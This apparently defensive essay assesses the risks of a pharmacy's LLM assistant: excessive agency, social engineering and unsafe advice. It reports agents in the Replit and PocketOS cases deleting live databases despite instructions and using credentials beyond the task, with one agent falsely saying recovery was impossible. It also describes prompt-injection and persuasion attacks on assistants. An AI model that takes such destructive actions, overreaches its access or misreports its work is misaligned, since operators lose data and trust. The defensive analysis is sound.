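Text planted in an email can make the pharmacy's assistant do only what the order system and payment account allow. The assistant has excessive agency if it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes this as a weakness through which unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output can lead to damaging actions, whatever the cause of that output. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list keeps the same three causes of excessive agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

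The easiest cause to spot is an assistant with more functions than it needs. The assistant has to look up orders, so the software company connects a ready-made order tool that can also cancel and delete orders. The assistant never needs to delete an order, but the model may still call that function. OWASP also warns about tools that developers tried out, replaced and forgot to disconnect.

A tool's permissions are what its account is allowed to do in the system it connects to. Suppose a software company's assistant switches from a tool that can read and delete orders to one that can only read them, but the new tool still logs in to the order system as an administrator. Anyone who gets hold of that login can still delete orders. The account's permissions are also excessive if it can open every customer's history when the assistant is answering only one customer.

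An assistant has too much autonomy if it can complete a serious action before a person or independent software has checked it. Paying a €900 refund overnight without such a check would be an example, even if refunds are part of the assistant's job and the payment account allows that amount.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program or user should have only the access needed to do the job. This limits the damage from mistakes and attacks. A pharmacy follows the principle if it gives its delivery driver customers' addresses but not their prescription records.

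In 1988, Norm Hardy described the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. For example, a pharmacy's LLM assistant may have access to an order database that a stranger can't open. If the stranger asks for a customer's order history and the assistant sends it, the order system has only received a valid request from the assistant's account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, so security teams must check on whose behalf an agent is acting.

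An assistant can satisfy least privilege overall and still be a confused deputy. The pharmacy's assistant serves every customer, so over a month it needs access to all their orders, but it needs only one customer's orders to answer a single email. Least privilege therefore has to apply to each request, which is harder with an agent than with ordinary software because the developer doesn't know in advance which steps the agent will choose.

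The US government asked for evidence on agent security in January 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-5) reports that respondents widely agreed that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting, and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Respondents chose to reply, and many presumably work on agent security, so their agreement is weak evidence of how worried other organisations are.

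### Harm without an attacker

Excessive agency needs its own entry in the assessment, not just a mention as something that makes prompt injection worse, because it can cause harm even when there is no injection to defend against. OWASP's triggers for excessive agency include false output from a harmless but badly written prompt or from a weak model. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) likewise separates attacks from the risk that "uncompromised models" cause harm. Two well-documented deletions show what the entry should cover.

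In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing and had repeated this in eleven warnings in capital letters.

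The agent needed a database for testing, but it could access the live one because Replit then used a single database for both purposes. SaaStr acknowledges that it never considered this possibility. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so the database kept accepting the agent's commands.

The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway and got the data back. SaaStr calls the agent's answer a lie, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could explain the answer without intent to deceive. Lemkin might have lost the data if he had believed the agent. Staff should therefore be able to find recovery instructions without asking the assistant.

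Most of this account comes from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data, which he wrote was "unacceptable and should never be possible", as Fortune (2025) reports. Within days, Replit began separating development and production databases, which would have protected the live data even if the agent had ignored every warning. It also announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them, though SaaStr doubts that this enforces a freeze.

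### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, another agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. Crane gives the founder's account, written the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate testing environment, when it found that a credential didn't match. It searched for an access token (a string of characters that works like a password) and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, and the volume turned out to contain the live database.

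The task needed access to the staging environment, but the agent could use any credential it found on the computer. One was a token that Crane had created to add and remove web domains, though it gave access to everything in the account.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have chosen a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or one environment within it. He concedes that Railway made the broadest token the easiest to choose. But the narrower tokens he describes limit how much of an account can be accessed, and he mentions limits on particular operations only for outside apps that log in on a user's behalf. If Crane's domain work was in the live environment, a token for that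 environment might still have allowed the deletion. His complaint that he couldn't limit a token to domain changes therefore looks fair, even if he was wrong that all tokens had the same reach.

At first, the most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. He spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while their customers arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered all the data from disaster backups it kept elsewhere. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records the loss of all backups, so an assessor who relied on it would think the damage was permanent.

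When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards and can make up one that fits the question. But it shows that the rules were available to the model and did not prevent the deletion. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and the Replit case supports this conclusion.

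Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the agent used the interface for software, which had no such delay. Railway has since added the delay to that interface. An organisation that connects an assistant to an existing system should check whether the system's safeguards are in the system itself or only on the screens that staff use.

### The Five Eyes guidance

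A week after the PocketOS deletion, six cybersecurity agencies published joint advice on agents. They come from the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its function needs, or when someone steals its credentials and acts in its name.
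- Design and configuration risks come from decisions made when building the system. For example, software may check an agent's permissions once at start-up and keep relying on that answer after circumstances change.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require restarts.
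- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, through which one error can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a result and nobody can tell which of them, or which design decision, caused it.

The PocketOS incident fits at least two of these categories, because the token had too many permissions and the agent chose a deletion nobody had requested. An assessor can use the categories to look for several causes of one event, but shouldn't count the entries as separate incidents.

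The agencies illustrate privilege risks with a hypothetical procurement agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. For convenience, the organisation gives it broad access to the finance system, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust whatever it produces. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this a confused deputy, because the attacker acts through the agent to do what they couldn't do directly. Nobody notices for a while because the logs show a trusted agent performing what look like normal tasks.

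The pharmacy's logs could mislead staff in the same way if they show only that "the assistant" changed an address. A useful entry would also record which email prompted the change and whether the sender had logged in.

Until security methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". At the pharmacy, this could mean holding each address change until the customer confirms it. But if a customer has moved and misses the confirmation message, her tablets may go to her old flat, which is the harm the pharmacy wanted to prevent. The assessment should count harm from delayed changes as well as from wrong ones.

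The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would keep the pharmacy's assistant away from order histories, because they reveal what medicines people take. But in the same document they recommend human approval and special credentials for high-impact actions, which agents limited to low-risk tasks would hardly need. It seems more sensible to treat the advice as a starting point. The pharmacy could begin by letting the assistant answer general questions, then add order lookups once it has tested the controls on them. The agencies recommend expanding gradually in this way, and suggest considering whether a simpler solution would work. For address changes, a web form might well be safer than any assistant.

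### Controls outside the model

Removing unnecessary tools is usually the easiest control. OWASP also advises against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command, when a narrow one would do. For example, the pharmacy's address tool could be limited to changing the delivery address of one unshipped order, rather than editing any field in a customer's record. But somebody has to build each narrow tool, and staff will want a broader one whenever a customer has an unusual request.

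Limiting tools doesn't help if the assistant can find another route to the same system, as the PocketOS agent did. OWASP therefore recommends that the connected system, not the model, decide whether each request is allowed. The order system would check every request, even from an assistant it had approved a minute earlier.

Limiting the assistant to the user's own rights can address the confused deputy problem. For example, an assistant helping a logged-in customer could access only her orders. This wouldn't have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent was using Crane's token and Crane was entitled to delete his own database. A user's rights can be far broader than her task requires, so the system should allow only actions that both her rights and the task permit.

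Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistake or theft remains dangerous. The agencies recommend access that expires when the job is done, instead of passwords and tokens that last indefinitely. With such a limit, Crane's token would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. But expiry gives no protection during the job, and nine seconds is shorter than any practical expiry time, so it works best together with narrow permissions.

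OWASP suggests rate limits, which restrict how many actions an assistant can take in a given period and give people time to notice a problem. A spending cap similarly limits how much money it can spend. The pharmacy might set its payment account to refuse any automatic refund above €50 and to stop after €500 a day. The daily limit is necessary because a fraudster could otherwise split a large claim into many small ones. It also gives the assessor a maximum daily cost for automatic refunds. But a fraudster could use up the €500 in the morning and delay refunds to honest customers, so refunds above the cap should go to staff rather than fail. Spending caps also don't protect patients from wrong answers about doses, because sending an answer doesn't involve a payment.

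An undo function can reverse a mistake whatever its cause, provided that someone notices in time and the assistant cannot delete the backup or cancel the delay. Crane had assumed that his backups were separate from the data, but Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data. The pharmacy should try restoring its order database before it connects the assistant, rather than rely on a supplier's description of the backups.

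Many of the assistant's most harmful actions can't be undone. The pharmacy can restore a deleted order, but if the assistant tells a woman's former partner which medicines she takes, the pharmacy can't reverse the disclosure. One remedy is to delay the action, for example by holding refunds for an hour before the money leaves. Delay works less well for replies to patients, because an answer about a missed dose may be useless an hour later.

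### Rules about combinations

Some permissions that are fairly harmless separately become dangerous when combined. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can then plant text that makes the agent read the private data and send it out. The pharmacy's assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, looks up orders and sends replies. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft.

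Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule, modelled on a policy of the same name for the Chromium browser. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

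If a job needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. Meta's rule differs from Willison's version mainly in C, which includes changing something even if no data leaves. It therefore covers a false address change, which can send heart tablets to an empty flat.

The rule leaves the pharmacy three designs. Without B, the assistant answers general questions but has no access to orders. Without C, it reads emails and orders but only drafts replies and refunds for staff to approve. Without A, it works only on text the pharmacy trusts, so it can't handle customers' emails.

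The limit applies to each session, but the assistant's saved notes can carry a stranger's text into a later session that seems to have no untrusted input. The pharmacy would have to treat such notes as untrusted whenever a later session loads them.

mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomes the rule as a hard boundary, in contrast to promises that somebody can fix prompt injection in the model. *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* points out how much the trifecta restricts what agents can be used for. This is a real cost, because the most useful assistants tend to be those that read messages, know the customer and can act. But it's an argument about whether to accept the risk, and doesn't show that the risk is smaller than Willison thinks.

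A more serious problem is that people can take the rule to guarantee more than it does. The diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any combination of two properties "Safe", whereas Meta claims only that the rule avoids the worst consequences of prompt injection. The Replit and PocketOS agents had access to sensitive systems and could change them, and neither account mentions any text from an outsider. Both were therefore "Safe" according to the diagram, yet both deleted a live database. The pharmacy's general-question assistant, which lacks property B, could still recommend a dangerous dose to a patient. An assessor can use the rule to find routes for attack, but a system that passes it still needs an entry on excessive agency.

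### Whether people read what they approve

The Rule of Two and the Five Eyes guidance both rely on human approval for the riskiest actions. Evoke Security (2025), a company that works on securing agents, objects that this shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". The worry is plausible. Prescribing software, for example, can produce so many warnings about drug interactions that people click past them.

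A high rate of user approval proves little by itself, although people who make this objection often cite it. Suppose the assistant proposes 400 refunds a month and 4 of them are fraudulent. A clerk who approves everything without reading it has an approval rate of 100%, only one percentage point higher than a clerk who rejects exactly the 4 fraudulent refunds.

A better measure is the share of bad requests the approver catches. The pharmacy can estimate it by adding fake bad requests to the refund queue and using software to block their payment. If staff catch 15 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 75%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The test should run during normal work, without warning, because people read more carefully when they know someone is checking.

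If staff miss too many, the pharmacy can require their approval for fewer requests. With 400 requests a month, they see about 20 each working day. If only refunds above €50 need approval, and these are a tenth of the total, they see about two a day. The agencies also insist that designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because an agent could leave out the action that matters most.

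Software developers face the same problem with coding agents, because approving every step can take up much of the time the agent saves. In 2026, Anthropic changed the default in its coding agent on several plans to auto mode, which asks for approval less often, as Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. With fewer requests, people may give each one more attention, but they then depend on the software to recognise which actions are risky. That trade-off is reasonable in a test environment with good backups, but poor when the agent can reach the only copy of a customer database.

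Approvers also need information that the assistant doesn't have. A clerk can't tell from an address-change request whether the customer has moved, so it makes more sense to ask the customer to confirm the change through the phone number already on her record. For refunds, the clerk needs the courier's delivery record beside the claim. Preferably, the order system should fetch that record, because a summary written by the assistant could contain the mistake the clerk is meant to catch.

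Nobody asked Crane to approve the deletion of his database, so his case doesn't show whether he would have read the request. He now wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a message to the owner's phone. He also suggests typing the volume's name as confirmation, but this would be weaker, because an agent that can find a token in an unrelated file can probably find a name too.

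## Social engineering of the assistant

Social engineering of the assistant means getting it to do something improper by deceiving or persuading it in conversation. The person may pose as someone else, claim a manager's approval, say the matter is urgent, appeal to sympathy, or keep asking after every refusal. For example, a €40 refund is within the pharmacy assistant's permissions and below its cap, so a customer who isn't entitled to one only has to give the assistant a reason to pay. Social engineering can also harm someone else at no loss to the pharmacy, such as when a man writes in his former partner's name and learns her new address.

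### Where it borders on other misuse

A persuasive lie is a direct prompt injection if the term covers any input that makes a model depart from what the developer intended. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) uses the term this way for customers who seek refunds and other concessions against the rules. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) instead treats such customers as a separate threat. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tests impersonation, false urgency and emotional pressure, and adds injected commands only in a separate "combined" condition.

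The narrower usage helps an assessor more because the remedies differ. Injected text is written to look like an instruction, whereas a customer who lies about a parcel is only making a false factual claim. Even a model that could perfectly distinguish instructions from factual claims might still pay the refund, because it is supposed to consider what customers report about their parcels.

Social engineering of an assistant can involve a request that is harmless in itself, such as changing a delivery address, and improper only when the wrong person makes it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little to prevent this kind of misuse. Jailbreaking differs because the request is usually harmful whoever makes it. An assistant that deceives its own users is a separate problem, in which the customer is the victim.

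Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a customer falsely claims that his parcel never came. If the pharmacy refunds small orders on the customer's word, this is ordinary refund fraud, because the assistant followed the policy and a clerk would have paid too. If the policy requires a courier's record of non-delivery, and he gets the assistant to skip that check by describing a sick child, he has socially engineered it. The pharmacy should list both, since a stricter policy would stop the fraud but wouldn't help if the assistant skips the checks already required.

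Another customer forwards a forged note in which the pharmacy's manager approves a €200 refund. If a genuine note would make the refund proper, the problem is a false claim, and somebody needs to check with the manager. The note can be mistaken for indirect injection because it arrives as a document. If it also tells the assistant to ignore its rules, it is an injection as well and needs both sets of controls.

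Bargaining is different because it may involve no deceit. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has a shop managed by an AI called Luna. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, asking Luna for a discount is the most consistent thing customers do there. This is fine if the shop lets the assistant give discounts, but it becomes a problem when the assistant gives more than its rules allow, and the customer may not know those rules. The assessment entry should therefore name the rule the assistant could break rather than depend on guesses about the customer's motives.

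### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the chat service Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, who talked it into offering numerous discount codes. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. After one employee asked why it offered a staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

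The same model refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. So a model that resists jailbreaking fairly well can still be easy to persuade to give up money. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius got a system for tracking customers and could see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic added a second agent as "CEO" to supervise it. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the CEO tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the entire price. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model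 and shared many blind spots, so a second agent may be a poor check on the first.

Procedures worked better. Anthropic told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, which made its offers more realistic. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made several and the employees were getting tired of asking for deals. Claudius still accepted claims without evidence. For example, it believed an employee who said that his whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the CEO.

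Anthropic then let journalists at The Wall Street Journal test Claudius, which ran a vending machine in their newsroom from mid-November 2025, at first on the older model. Claudius kept to the rules while only a few people were in the chat, but gave way after nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter sent more than 140 messages before Claudius announced a free-for-all. A colleague then cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It ended up with a loss of more than $1,000.

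The newer version, which had a CEO agent, refused price cuts until the reporter produced forged board papers suspending the CEO's authority. Claudius passed these on to the CEO agent, which eventually accepted them, and everything was free again. This is a real example of the forged manager's note. A list of board members that customers couldn't edit would have exposed the forgery.

These customers were playful and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic said the model had fewer guardrails than the one it provides to Claude users. Anthropic also suggested that the long message history may have made the model lose track of its goals. Project Vend shows which tricks can work but not how often paying customers would try them.

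### The one-dollar car

The best-known early case, from December 2023, involved a ChatGPT-based assistant on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. The Decoder reports that one user, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager and got the price of a car down from $18,633 to $17,300. Another, Chris Bakke, got the assistant to "agree" to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* attributes that answer to a crafted prompt, which makes it closer to direct prompt injection. Fraser's use of a false identity is the better example of social engineering.

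Upworthy's *Prankster tricks a GM chatbot* reports that the dealership shut the chatbot down and didn't honour the sale of a car worth over $76,000 for one dollar. According to Gizmodo, the head of the company that supplied the chatbot defended it, saying that the logs showed people trying for hours and that it had resisted many attempts. That may well be true, but users lost nothing when an attempt failed, and they needed only one success to screenshot.

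In this case staff could decline to sell the car, but they have less chance to intervene when the assistant itself can make payments. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Amazon Web Services had added refund-processing agents to its customer service software.

### Whether persuasion works in controlled tests

Anecdotes can't show whether persuasion caused a model to comply, since it might have complied anyway. In 2025, researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, tested this with seven classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority. They ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, using the same requests with and without each technique. The requests were ones the model was supposed to refuse: to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance.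 Compliance rose from 33% without the techniques to 72% with them.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, ran a stricter version on three newer models that reason before answering. In 126,000 conversations about restricted substances, persuasion techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Each technique had some effect. The largest came from getting the model to grant an easier, related request first, which raised compliance from 47% to 83%. The researchers warn against ranking the techniques, because the results depended heavily on how they wrote each message.

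The difference in compliance between the paired messages matters more than the compliance rates themselves, because the researchers chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. The requests were also closer to jailbreaking than to a false refund claim. The studies are good evidence that social cues affect what models do, but they don't measure how often a customer could get money this way.

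*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop where the assistant has 33 tools, a customer database and a written policy. Another model plays a customer who hasn't seen the policy and wants something the policy explicitly forbids, such as moving a gift-card balance to a new email address. The customer has a cover story and changes tactics whenever the assistant resists.

The six assistants failed in 28% to 48% of cases, and in 39% on average. When the simulated customer had the same goal but no prepared tactics, the average was about 20%. These figures probably overstate how often the assistants made improper concessions, because an assistant also fails if it refuses the forbidden request but then doesn't carry out a permitted alternative that the customer accepts.

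In another version, the customer first made an honest, unrelated request in the same conversation, and the average failure rate rose to 56%. The length of the conversation alone doesn't seem to explain the rise, because two of the models failed less often in ordinary attacks that took about as many turns. Resending the whole policy just before the attack didn't help either of the two models tested this way, so the pharmacy shouldn't expect much from reminding its assistant of the rules.

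The benchmark has only 17 basic scenarios, all in retail, and its simulated customers don't get bored or fear arrest. Keeping the policy secret is unlikely to help much, since these customers never saw it. Nakash and colleagues found that persuasion based on knowledge of the policy worked better than standard jailbreaks, so secrecy may help a little, but honest customers need to know when they can get a refund.

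### The Instagram password resets

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant for people who can't log in. They asked it to send the password-reset link for someone else's account to their own email address, and it did. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system should have rejected any address that didn't match the one on the account. It didn't check properly because of a bug in separate code. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, kept the attackers out of accounts that had it.

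The attacks began around 17 April, and Meta discovered them on 31 May. Meta notified 20,225 people, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. That is about 450 accounts a day. The true number may be lower because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners, as SecurityWeek points out. SecurityWeek also reports that criminals shared videos and instructions.

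It is debatable whether this was social engineering, because the attackers hardly had to persuade the assistant. They claimed accounts that weren't theirs and asked for access. Press reports describe hackers tricking a chatbot, while Meta says the tool "worked properly" and blames the faulty check. Both descriptions fit, because the assistant did not catch the false identity and the software that should have caught it failed.

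Meta's description is more useful to an assessor. According to Meta, the software behind the conversation was supposed to stop an impostor, whatever he told the assistant. Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool, and it is reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

### Why the conversation can't settle identity or entitlement

Before the assistant changes an address or pays a refund, the pharmacy needs to know who is asking (identity) and whether that person may have what they ask for (entitlement). The customer's words can't establish either. A woman who has moved and a former partner who wants her tablets sent elsewhere can write the same email. A more capable model may detect a clumsy lie, but no model can tell from the text of that email which of them sent it.

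The order system has facts that the person in the conversation didn't supply, such as the phone number on the account, the courier's record and earlier refunds. This is another reason for connected systems to authorise each action themselves, as OWASP and Google's Android Developers guidance, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, recommend.

In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad and colleagues added software that checked each proposed change against fixed rules, but average failure fell only from 39% to 31%. The checks had access to the database and the proposed action but not the conversation, so they could miss violations that were evident only from the customer's messages. They also couldn't make an assistant finish a legitimate task. A second model that read the whole conversation brought failure down to 30%, but two of the six assistants then did worse on a score that combines refusing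 improper requests with serving honest customers.

Software can enforce a rule only if it has the facts the rule depends on. If the pharmacy requires a customer's consent before changing an address, and that consent appears only in an email, the order system has nothing reliable to check. The pharmacy could ask the customer to confirm the change in her account, which would give the order system a record that the assistant didn't write.

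### Whether people would do any better

Human staff fall for the same tricks as an assistant. NHI Management Group, an industry group concerned with digital identities, warns that attackers abuse help desks whose staff can skip verification under pressure. Account recovery is an especially attractive target because it serves people who have lost their usual means of proving who they are.

In a single conversation, the assistant may well be harder to deceive than a tired clerk, but an attacker can try the assistant many more times. Suppose a false story works on the clerk 5% of the time and on the assistant 1% of the time. A fraudster who phones the clerk twice before she recognises his voice can expect 0.1 successes. If he has 200 chats with the assistant, he can expect two.

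A false story that deceives one assistant may also work at every other shop with the same software, whereas clerks differ and warn each other. But the company that provides the software can also correct or switch off every copy at once. Meta disabled its tool on the day it discovered the attacks, though they had been going on for about six weeks by then.

The objection is a fair reason not to demand perfection from the assistant, but it doesn't justify dropping the checks. NHI Management Group wants them for human staff too, and says nobody should reset access on persuasion alone.

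### Controls for the pharmacy

The obvious first step is to authenticate the customer with a login or a code sent to the phone number on their record. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (NIST, 2025) defines levels of assurance for identity checks, which could help the pharmacy match the strength of the check to the request.

Account recovery and changes to contact details need particular care. If a stranger persuades the assistant to replace the phone number on an account, the next verification code will go to that stranger. The pharmacy should confirm such a change through the old number and have another procedure for people who have lost access to it. NHI Management Group recommends requiring independent proof and keeping recovery separate from routine support. The father who doesn't use email could visit the shop or name his daughter as his representative in advance.

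Logging in proves who a customer is but doesn't show that he is owed a refund, so the order system needs its own rules to deal with customers who lie about their parcels. It could refuse a lost-parcel refund unless the courier's record shows no delivery, and pay refunds only to the card used for the order. The second rule makes refunds useless to someone who has taken over another person's account. Neither rule helps when a customer claims that tablets arrived crushed, because only the customer can see them. The pharmacy could ask for a photograph, though customers can fake one, or accept some losses on cheap items.

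Refund limits per customer reduce how much a fraudster can gain by deceiving the assistant. Suppose the order system allows two automatic refunds per customer each year and sends any further claims to staff. If 2% of parcels really go missing, independently of each other, an honest customer with 12 orders a year has about a 0.15% chance of losing three or more. Among 5,000 such customers, about eight would have a claim sent to staff each year. In practice, losses will cluster, for example in a building where thieves take parcels from the hallway, so claims above the limit should be reviewed rather than automatically refused. A fraudster can also open several accounts, so it makes sense to count refunds by card and delivery address too.

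The assistant can hand a request over to a clerk instead of granting or refusing it. The clerk still needs the order system's records, not just the assistant's summary, so that handover doesn't let customers avoid the checks. Staff also need to be available. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), a rule that takes effect on 1 January requires businesses to try to connect Californian customers with a person within 15 minutes, or call them back. Under this time pressure, a clerk without access to the courier's record may be as easy to persuade as the assistant.

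Finally, somebody should regularly review unusual concessions. The pharmacy could record the evidence behind each one and look first at those that rest only on the customer's word. It should add up the value of discounts, refunds, credits and free replacements, because a fall in one can hide a rise in another, as happened with Claudius's discounts and refunds. Some counts should always be zero, such as the number of reset links sent to addresses not on the account. If Meta had kept that count daily, it could have discovered the attacks in April.

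## Unsafe advice

Unsafe advice is wrong or unsuitable guidance that could harm a person who acts on it, such as a wrong dose or false reassurance about a symptom. Most customers who get a harmful answer from the pharmacy's assistant will not have tried to trick it. They ask a question, believe the answer and act on it. Misinformation, the nearest equivalent on OWASP's list, ranked near the top of the incident data.

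A use can count as foreseeable misuse even when the customer means no harm. It only has to fall outside the intended purpose and be likely given ordinary behaviour, and people predictably ask an assistant for more than its provider built it for. If an assistant explains a leaflet well, it may seem able to explain a rash too. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu et al., 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose LLM tool for health information or advice in the past year. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots advise patients on seeking care, cites a finding that 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. The assistant's answer can therefore determine whether some patients see a professional at all.

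### Wrong, out of scope, or wrong for this person

If a pharmacy's LLM assistant gives a wrong answer about a missed tablet, that is a failure, whereas asking it for a diagnosis is foreseeable misuse, even if the answer is right. A more accurate model would help in both cases, but the pharmacy also has to decide whether the assistant should answer requests for a diagnosis at all.

An answer can also be correct and still dangerous. The leaflet's usual adult dose of a painkiller may be too much for a customer whose cold remedy contains the same drug. She asks a sensible question and the assistant quotes the leaflet correctly, but neither mentions the cold remedy. A test that compares answers with the leaflet would mark this one as correct. Whether relying on the answer counts as misuse depends on the assistant's intended purpose. If the provider offers only general information, a customer who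 treats it as personal advice is misusing the assistant in a very predictable way. If the provider promises advice tailored to her, the unsafe answer is a failure of the assistant rather than misuse.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the same reply linked to a page stating that the airline accepts no claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, applied within a week and didn't get the refund. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline still couldn't agree.

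Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss.

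Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The argument would have been surprising even for a human employee, since companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

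The airline's other argument was that Moffatt could have followed the link and found the correct rule. It matters more to an assessor because many organisations rely on a similar one. Rivers replied that Air Canada hadn't explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. He found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

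The decision has limited authority because it comes from a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today points out. It also isn't evidence about language models in particular, because the airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked. But the same mistake could easily happen at the pharmacy. A customer could ask about the refund policy, which the assistant is meant to answer questions about, and get an answer that contradicts the policy page.

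### Tessa

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, closed its human-run helpline and directed people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* reports that the decision followed a vote by the helpline's employees to unionise. Users soon posted screenshots of Tessa recommending dieting and calorie restriction. According to Patient Safety Learning's *USA*, users said it kept doing so even after they told it about an eating disorder. Counting calories is common advice for people who want to lose weight, but it can be dangerous for someone with anorexia.

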